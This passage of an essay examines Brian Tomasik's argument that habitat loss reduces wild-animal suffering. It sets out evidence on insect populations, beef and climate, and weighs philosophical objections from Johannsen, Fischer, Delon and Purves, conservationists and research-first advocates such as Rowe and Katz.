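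Other recent results are mixed. The US weather-radar data in *Systematic Continental Scale Monitoring by Weather Surveillance Radar Shows Fewer Insects* show stable numbers overall, but this could hide an earlier fall. Neff, Bollmann and colleagues (2026), in *Ninety-year trends reveal sharpest insect declines in the mid-twentieth century*, found that the worst losses came before most modern surveys began. Bourhis, Milne and colleagues (2026), in *Cinderella Biodiversity*, found increases among small flying insects and spiders that researchers usually neglect, using 30 years of trap catches from four British sites. Four sites can't settle a global question, but small, neglected species matter most to a count of animals.

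Together, the studies make it likely that there are fewer insects on land than a century ago, at least in the regions people have monitored. They don't show that habitat loss is the main reason. Other possible causes Crocker lists include pesticides, warming, light pollution and nitrogen. A pesticide can kill insects without reducing plant growth, so it may leave food for other animals. For the sea, the evidence is weakly against Tomasik.

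### Beef

Farming is the main way people change how land is used, so Tomasik's argument has consequences for diet. Livestock grazing alone uses 26% of the world's ice-free land. Tomasik suspects that beef reduces wild-animal suffering, and he cites Carl Shulman, who made the case in 2013. Shulman drew on work by Gaverick Matheny, who had argued that raising livestock displaces wild animals and so deprives many of them of lives worth living. Shulman pointed out that if those lives are net-negative, the same displacement is a benefit of eating meat.

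Cattle farming displaces wild animals in two ways. Farmers often replace forest with pasture or feed crops that produce less plant matter, and then cattle and people eat plants that would otherwise have fed wild animals. Most wild animals are small invertebrates, which turn food into body tissue more efficiently than cattle do, so the food that one cow eats could support a very large number of them. Shulman was criticizing advocates who held that wild animals' misery dwarfs that of farm animals but also called vegan campaigns the best way to reduce suffering in the short term. Their own view implied that a successful campaign would do more harm than good in the short term. Shulman himself was agnostic about whether wild lives are bad, and he didn't conclude that people should eat beef.

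The strength of the case depends on the land. A ranch cut out of rainforest probably prevents far more wild animals from existing than one on existing prairie, where the main effect is that cattle eat grass that insects would have eaten. The case also depends on which animals are sentient and how much each one counts. Shulman noted that if small invertebrates feel nothing and animals count in proportion to the size of their nervous systems, domestic animals matter more than wild ones and the conclusion reverses. The case is weaker for chickens and pigs than for cattle, because they use less land for the same amount of meat and far more of them suffer on farms.

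Tomasik (2008), in *How does vegetarianism impact wild-animal suffering?*, found the overall effect of giving up meat unclear and suggested avoiding chicken until there is more research. The effect is unclear partly because cattle contribute to climate change, and Tomasik, in a discussion of Shulman's argument, put the chance that warming reduces wild-animal suffering at about 50%.

### Millions of years

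The effects of warming and extinction could outlast any farm. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that warming and extinction will probably reduce the number of arthropods (insects, spiders, crustaceans and their relatives) for a very long time, and estimates about a 65% chance that humanity reduces wild-animal suffering in the long run.

Environmental damage could also leave more animals to suffer. Warm places have more insects than cold ones, and the species that survive mass extinctions tend to be small and quick to breed. Tomasik replies that damaged ecosystems stay unproductive for so long that these effects matter less. He relies partly on Alvarez and colleagues, who studied fossil plankton from after the extinction that killed the dinosaurs. They found that plankton communities were unstable for 1.8 million years and that the number of species took about 10 million years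 to recover.

The essay's evidence about how many animals will be alive is weak. It relies heavily on charts of how many kinds of animal existed at different times, which don't measure how many individuals there were. Alvarez and colleagues found that the plankton community became stable, and the ocean's carbon cycle recovered, while the number of species was still low, so an ecosystem can apparently work well again long before its diversity returns. The author also supports the claim that productive places have more arthropods with a ranking from ChatGPT, and admits to not knowing how far to trust it.

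The essay's largest figure rests on an unmeasured assumption that people now living reduce the number of insects by 1% for a million years. If 10¹⁸ insects are alive at any moment, that reduction prevents 10²² years of insect life. The essay credited each dollar given to charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, with preventing a trillion of those years. One commenter pointed out that a trillion is roughly the figure for each life saved, since 10²² divided among about 10¹⁰ people is 10¹².

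The same commenter objected that soil nematodes, tiny worms that vastly outnumber insects, probably matter more to total animal welfare than arthropods do. A 2019 survey by van den Hoogen and colleagues found more nematodes per gram of dry soil in colder regions, so warming may reduce their number. That would reduce suffering if their lives are bad, but destroy happiness if their lives are good. The survey also casts doubt on plant growth as a guide to animal numbers, because less grows in cold regions than in the tropics, yet their soil holds more nematodes. Anyone who doubts that a worm with a few hundred neurons can suffer will give this objection little weight, but the expected-value reasoning that makes insects important to Tomasik also applies to nematodes.

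### Can anyone predict the effect?

The philosophers Nicolas Delon and Duncan Purves accept that suffering in nature gives people a reason to act. But in *Wild Animal Suffering is Intractable* (2018), they argue that because of these difficulties, large interventions are as likely to increase that suffering as to reduce it.

They describe an ecosystem as having several possible states, or regimes, separated by thresholds. A lake may absorb years of pollution with little visible change and then turn murky and full of algae. The outcome depends partly on the lake's history, so the same disturbance can have different results in two places. Species that serve the same ecological function make an ecosystem more resilient, because one can take over when another disappears. Removing species therefore makes sudden shifts more likely. Climate change adds to the uncertainty, as do future technologies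 and policies, which nobody can foresee.

Their main examples are proposals to edit the genes of wild animals, either so that prey have fewer young or so that predators eat plants. Such changes would work through the food web, where one species' gain is another's loss. Tomasik's method, reducing plant growth, is cruder, but its effect on total animal metabolism is easier to predict. He compares it to changing the total amount of money in an isolated economy. If someone gives a million dollars to 2,000 people there, it is hard to say who will end up with how much, but the total is a million. Likewise, an ecosystem with half as much food can't support the same total animal metabolism for long, unless animals were leaving much of the food uneaten.

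In a footnote on habitat loss, Delon and Purves reply to Tomasik that nobody can reliably rule out other major effects of ecological damage, that further moral considerations weigh against taking the risk, and that his strategy assumes the lives it prevents are not worth living. The first reply is strong in cases of logging, pollution or overfishing, which leave plenty of food that different animals may come to eat. It is weaker in the case of paving a meadow, which leaves almost nothing to eat there. Even then, the builder may displace a farm, and the farmer may irrigate dry land somewhere else. To predict the total effect, people would need to account for those changes too. Before anyone attempts a large-scale intervention, Delon and Purves want ecologists to develop models that reliably forecast its effects on ecosystems and on the well-being of the animals in them.

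## Would it be right to destroy habitat for this reason?

A utilitarian who believes that most wild animals have net-negative lives and that clearing a habitat leaves fewer of them has a reason to clear it, unless a better way of helping is available. But clearing the habitat also kills animals that already live there, and most people think it is wrong to kill one individual just because others would benefit.

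### Killing some animals to spare others

Johannsen's objection in his book *Wild Animal Ethics* relies on moderate deontology, the view that harming some to benefit others is wrong unless the benefit passes a high threshold. On this view, killing one person to save two is wrong, but killing one to save 10 billion would be justified. Johannsen thinks most young r-strategists have bad lives, but animals that reach maturity probably have lives worth living, because they have time for pleasure and have learned to cope with danger. Clearing a forest would kill these adults. In his view, preventing miserable lives is good but doesn't justify killing them.

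In *Two Challenges to Johannsen on Habitat Destruction*, the philosopher Bob Fischer (2022) doubts that this defence works. People put down a dog whose life has become miserable without thinking they have violated its rights. Fischer therefore takes the argument to protect only animals whose lives are worth continuing, and there may be very few of those.

Johannsen compared the lives of mature wild animals to those of people in absolute poverty, and added that the animals' lives were probably somewhat worse. Fischer would choose absolute poverty over death, but he thinks such a life is barely worth living, and that a slightly worse one without the goods of human company may not be. He also argues that people overlook how much of an ordinary day they spend hungry, tired, itchy or too cold, and so probably underestimate the same discomforts in animals. He cites research on marriages, business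 teams and students suggesting that people need about three good experiences for each bad one to judge the whole positively.

Johannsen replies that adults learn not to mind familiar pains. He distinguishes mere pain from suffering, which is pain that greatly bothers the animal, and holds that only suffering counts for more than an equal amount of pleasure. The three-to-one ratio is also weak evidence about animals because it concerns how people rate a marriage or a team. Someone can be unhappy with a marriage and still have a life worth living.

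### How many bad lives justify one killing?

Even if many adults have good lives, Fischer thinks there are too few of them to block the argument. He isn't sure that it would be wrong to kill one animal to save 100. If the threshold for killing one were 1,000 saved, species with enormous broods could still produce enough miserable young to justify killing the adults. If it were 10 billion, Fischer replies that future animals count too, and as long as the habitat exists, miserable animals will keep being born there until their number passes any threshold. Future animals with good lives don't offset them, because Fischer applies a version of the Asymmetry, on which people have a duty to prevent bad lives but no duty to allow good ones.

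The pair of fish with 1,000 young shows how much depends on the threshold. Clearing their habitat prevents 998 early deaths per generation, or 499 for each adult it kills. This example assumes that all these short lives are bad.

| Bad lives that must be prevented for each adult killed | Generations needed |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 |
| 10 billion | about 20 million |

Nobody can keep a habitat empty for 20 million generations, so the highest threshold protects these fish in practice. Including insects could change that. According to Abraham Rowe's *Three necessary pillars for wild animal welfare at scale* (2026), 100 square kilometres of land can hold about 10 trillion arthropods, or 100 billion per square kilometre. Suppose that clearing one square kilometre kills 1,000 animals with good lives and prevents 100 billion bad arthropod lives a year. After only 100 years, the clearing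 would have prevented 10 billion bad lives for each good life it ended.

But that result assumes that no arthropod has a good life. If just one in a thousand of those living there did, the clearing would kill 100 million more animals with good lives, and reaching the threshold would take about 10 million years. Fischer's argument from future numbers therefore depends much more than he suggests on his other claim, that hardly any wild animals have good lives. It also depends on the Asymmetry, because if future good lives count as much as bad ones, the ratio for the fish stays at 499 to 1 however long the land is bare.

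### Dulling pain instead

Johannsen concedes that 10 billion was an arbitrary figure, that the real threshold is lower, and that the number of future animals may well exceed it. But he adds that killing is justified only if it is necessary to prevent the harm and the harm is comparable to death, so preventing 10 billion headaches would not justify killing anyone.

Johannsen thinks killing is unnecessary because people could use a gene drive, which spreads a chosen trait through a wild population over generations. An animal normally passes a copy of a gene to about half its offspring. A gene drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so nearly all the offspring inherit it, and it can spread even if it doesn't help them survive. Johannsen proposes attaching a trait that makes pain bother young r-strategists less for their first few weeks, which is longer than most of them live. They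 would still feel pain and avoid danger. Because just as many young would be born, he expects little effect on predators or the rest of the ecosystem. Researchers have already produced mice with a reduced capacity for suffering.

The same technique affects whether his second condition is met. Johannsen thinks that preventing a life of suffering can be comparable to preventing a death, but that preventing a short life of mild aches is more like preventing a headache. So even if the young animals' lives remained net-negative, preventing them would no longer justify killing adults.

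Fischer's main doubt about gene drives is how long they would take. They would need years of research and then a programme to spread them, and many things could go wrong. By Johannsen's own account, a staggering number of animals would have bad lives in the meantime. People are already destroying habitat, but nobody is yet using gene drives to relieve wild animals' pain. Gene drives would also be hard to scale, since each spreads only among animals that breed with one another. Each species would generally need its own, and there may be 5.5 million insect species, most of which scientists have never described.

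If gene drives were 30 years away and the fish bred once a year, clearing their habitat now would prevent 30 × 499 = 14,970 early deaths for each adult killed. That is enough if the threshold is 1,000 but far too few if it is 10 billion. Neither philosopher has a way to determine the right threshold, so the prospect of gene drives doesn't settle whether killing is necessary now.

Fischer doesn't favour habitat destruction, but he thinks its opponents need a better argument than Johannsen's, and he suggests two. They could show that the evidence for net-negative lives is weaker than he has made it look, or they could reject hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain determine how well a life goes. If hedonism is false, an animal could have a life worth living even if it contained more pain than pleasure.

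In a paper published in December 2025, James Curtin of Monash University accepted that reducing populations is the one intervention whose effects people can predict, which makes it an exception to Delon and Purves's doubts about large interventions. But he argued that it wrongly trades animals alive now for future ones. Someone who thinks this trade becomes acceptable above some threshold would agree with him only when the number of future animals is too small to reach it. In a conference talk, Curtin (2026) added that the population ethics behind such interventions leads to a world of humans or posthumans rather than a garden of Eden full of happy animals, and he called this "inherently anti-ecological".

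### The conservationists' objection

Conservationists often accept killing animals for a larger goal. In New Zealand, for example, they kill rats, stoats and possums as invasive species. So they can't reject Tomasik's argument merely because it sacrifices some animals, but they disagree with him about which goals justify doing so.

*The emerging movement against wild animal suffering* (Sandler and Palmer 2025) sets out the main objections without endorsing them. One is that ecosystems have cultural, historical and scientific value that can't be reduced to animal welfare. On this view, destroying a forest is a loss even if it makes no animal worse off. Johannsen replies that nature has only the value that people give it, and that it is wrong to value predation for its own sake when it causes so much harm. But a conservationist can value a forest without valuing predation. It is harder for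 conservationists to explain why a forest's history or beauty should outweigh suffering on the scale that Tomasik describes.

Another objection is that remaking nature for animals' benefit would lack humility, because a small group of people, probably affluent and highly educated, would be claiming to know what was best for the animals. Earlier promises to use nature wisely often ended in serious damage. Johannsen accepts that ignorance is a reason to leave nature alone, but only while people lack the knowledge to intervene responsibly.

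Sandler and Palmer also describe an apparent reduction to absurdity. If wild animals' welfare is very poor, people can't improve it, and it matters more than other environmental values, then the best policy would seem to be to reduce the number of sentient wild animals. The massive loss of wild vertebrates over the past 50 years would then look like a good thing.

Tomasik accepts this implication. If most animals die painfully soon after birth, it isn't absurd to welcome fewer births. People dismayed by the decline may be thinking of elephants and songbirds, while Tomasik is thinking mainly of the young that starve. Someone who finds the implication intolerable can reject one of the three premises and still care about wild-animal suffering, because the argument needs all three. Johannsen, for example, rejects the premise that people can't improve wild animals' lives.

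Tomasik defends his position with a thought experiment in which factories raise human babies to be eaten alive within weeks or months, except for one in 20, who gets three fairly good years. You have time either to rescue the babies in five factories or to promote building projects that will destroy 100 factories with the babies inside. Tomasik would choose to destroy the 100, since no more babies would then be raised there. The thought experiment makes his reasoning easier to understand, but it assumes both claims that his critics dispute, that the lives are terrible and that rescue can reach only a few.

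Critics may also ask why the argument doesn't apply to people who live in extreme misery. Tomasik answers that he knows of no human population in which most people have net-negative lives that are unlikely to improve soon. He adds that in practice the choice is between helping people in extreme misery and leaving them alone.

### Risks to people, species and attitudes

Some people depend on particular habitats to survive. Fischer considers whether Johannsen could use this as a defence, but thinks it covers few cases. He adds that if destroying a habitat cost one human life and saved 100,000 animals from net-negative lives, it is hard to see how a supporter of animal rights could object. Many other people would object because they give far more weight to a human life than to an animal's. People who live elsewhere can also depend on a habitat, since damage to its soil and water can affect their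 food supplies.

Extinction raises a different problem, because it is usually permanent. People who spare a rainforest can still clear it later, but if they clear it and then learn that its animals had good lives, they can't bring back the species that lived only there. In *Wild Animal Suffering Is Not Intractable*, the philosopher Katz (2026) defends a cautious approach to intervention partly for this reason. He regards species as building blocks from which people might one day assemble better ecosystems, so losing them leaves fewer options. He also argues that large disturbances tend to favour fast-breeding, short-lived animals, the kind whose lives Tomasik thinks are worst.

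Waiting also allows suffering that nobody can undo. The argument from extinction is therefore strongest for places with unique species, and it gives little reason to spare a meadow whose plants and animals are common elsewhere.

Even a consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, might have reason not to destroy habitat. In *Consequentialism and Nonhuman Animals*, John and Sebo (2020) discuss the "Logic of the Logger", the argument that if wild animals have negative well-being, exterminating them would improve the world. They reply that taking part in such destruction would teach people to value animals less, which could do more harm in the long run.

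John and Sebo's evidence comes mainly from research on meat. In one experiment, people who had just eaten dried beef rated a cow's claim to moral concern at 5.57 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.08 among people who had eaten nuts. Eating an animal is quite different from building on a field, and nobody in the experiment was trying to reduce suffering. Tomasik points out that surgeons cut people open without becoming violent, and that covering a lawn with gravel might kill fewer invertebrates than mowing it every week. John and Sebo's concern seems more plausible for a public campaign to destroy forests than for a gravelled lawn.

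### Research before intervention

Many effective altruists who take wild-animal suffering seriously would rather fund research than destroy habitat. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill called it plausible, though uncertain, that wild animals' lives are worse than nothing on average, and noted that if so, humanity's expansion has been good from the animals' point of view. But in episode 156 of the podcast *Conversations with Tyler* (2022), he said he would be "pretty wary of just paving over the jungle" on the basis of such shaky estimates, and called for more research.

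The charity Wild Animal Initiative funds scientists to do that research and tries to build an academic field around it. Rowe, who co-founded the charity and whose spouse works there, argues that before anyone can help wild animals on a large scale, the field needs ways to measure welfare, ways to monitor small animals remotely, and ecological models that predict what an intervention will do. The most ambitious general model, Madingley, sorts organisms into nine broad categories and divides land into blocks of about 100 square kilometres, so it can't predict what would happen to the insects on one farm if the farmer stopped using pesticides. Rowe thinks changes in land use could affect more animals than almost anything else, but that they are "completely off the table" without much more research.

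Rowe expects this work to take decades and tried to estimate whether it would be worth the money. His model assumes that $240 million would pay for the science and one intervention, which would make the lives of animals on 1.9 million acres 1% better for one to five years. He gave the whole plan a one-in-200 chance of success. The plan still came out ten times as cost-effective as campaigns for cage-free eggs, or about twice as cost-effective by a stricter comparison. Rowe acknowledges that the model is simple and unlikely to match reality, and that science alone can't determine when a life is worth living, which is one of the main points on which Tomasik and his critics disagree.

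Some supporters of wild-animal welfare are impatient with this plan. In the forum discussion *Wild Animal Initiative: When does research become impact?*, a critic asked whether donors were funding an open-ended project "with no agreed stopping rule". The charity's science director answered that its ultimate aim is research that can guide action.

Katz thinks people could act sooner by choosing interventions with large benefits and small ecological risks. One candidate is eliminating the warble fly, whose larvae burrow under the skin of cattle and deer. The fly causes great discomfort but rarely kills its host, and farmers have largely eliminated it from domestic herds without obvious damage to ecosystems. Other candidates are vaccines against the most painful diseases and trials on islands or fenced land, where mistakes are less likely to spread. Removing a disease can still lead to more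 animals and therefore more hunger, so Katz would start with diseases that are worse than whatever would limit the population instead. He thinks reducing nature might do more good than improving it, but he prefers improvement because it is so hard to know which is better and because destruction would be politically unpopular.

Projects such as vaccinating wild animals would reach only a tiny fraction of them, which is why Tomasik prefers habitat loss. But a failed vaccine trial would do far less damage than clearing a rainforest for a mistaken reason.

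### Tomasik's reservations

Tomasik has warned against pushing habitat destruction too hard, partly because it could worsen human conflict. Losing topsoil, for example, probably reduces plant growth and so the number of wild animals, but shortages of food and other resources can contribute to wars and arms races. He fears that less cooperation between countries could greatly increase suffering in the distant future, perhaps by more than the loss of topsoil prevents.

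He also worries about a backlash. Many people love nature, and if they come to associate concern for wild animals with destroying forests, they may reject that concern permanently. He compares this to the harm that violent animal-liberation activists did to the campaign against animal experiments.

For these reasons, Tomasik thinks advocates should prioritize stopping people from spreading wildlife beyond Earth. People might one day introduce plants and animals to Mars, send microbes to other planetary systems, or run simulations of nature detailed enough to contain suffering. These projects could involve far more animals than live on Earth. He also expects this case to be easier to make, because few people are attached to ecosystems that don't exist yet. But the cause sounds like science fiction and gives people little to do now.

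In a reply to another critic, however, Tomasik argued for more direct action. He wrote that the harm to the movement's reputation would have to be very large to outweigh the suffering that habitat loss prevents, and that he preferred to help animals now and worry about public relations later. He suggested dampening public enthusiasm for conservation and, if further research supported it, opposing campaigns against palm oil, which often comes from plantations on former rainforest. He agreed that lobbying against the spread of wildlife was promising, but said he didn't know whether it would do more good per dollar than increasing habitat loss.
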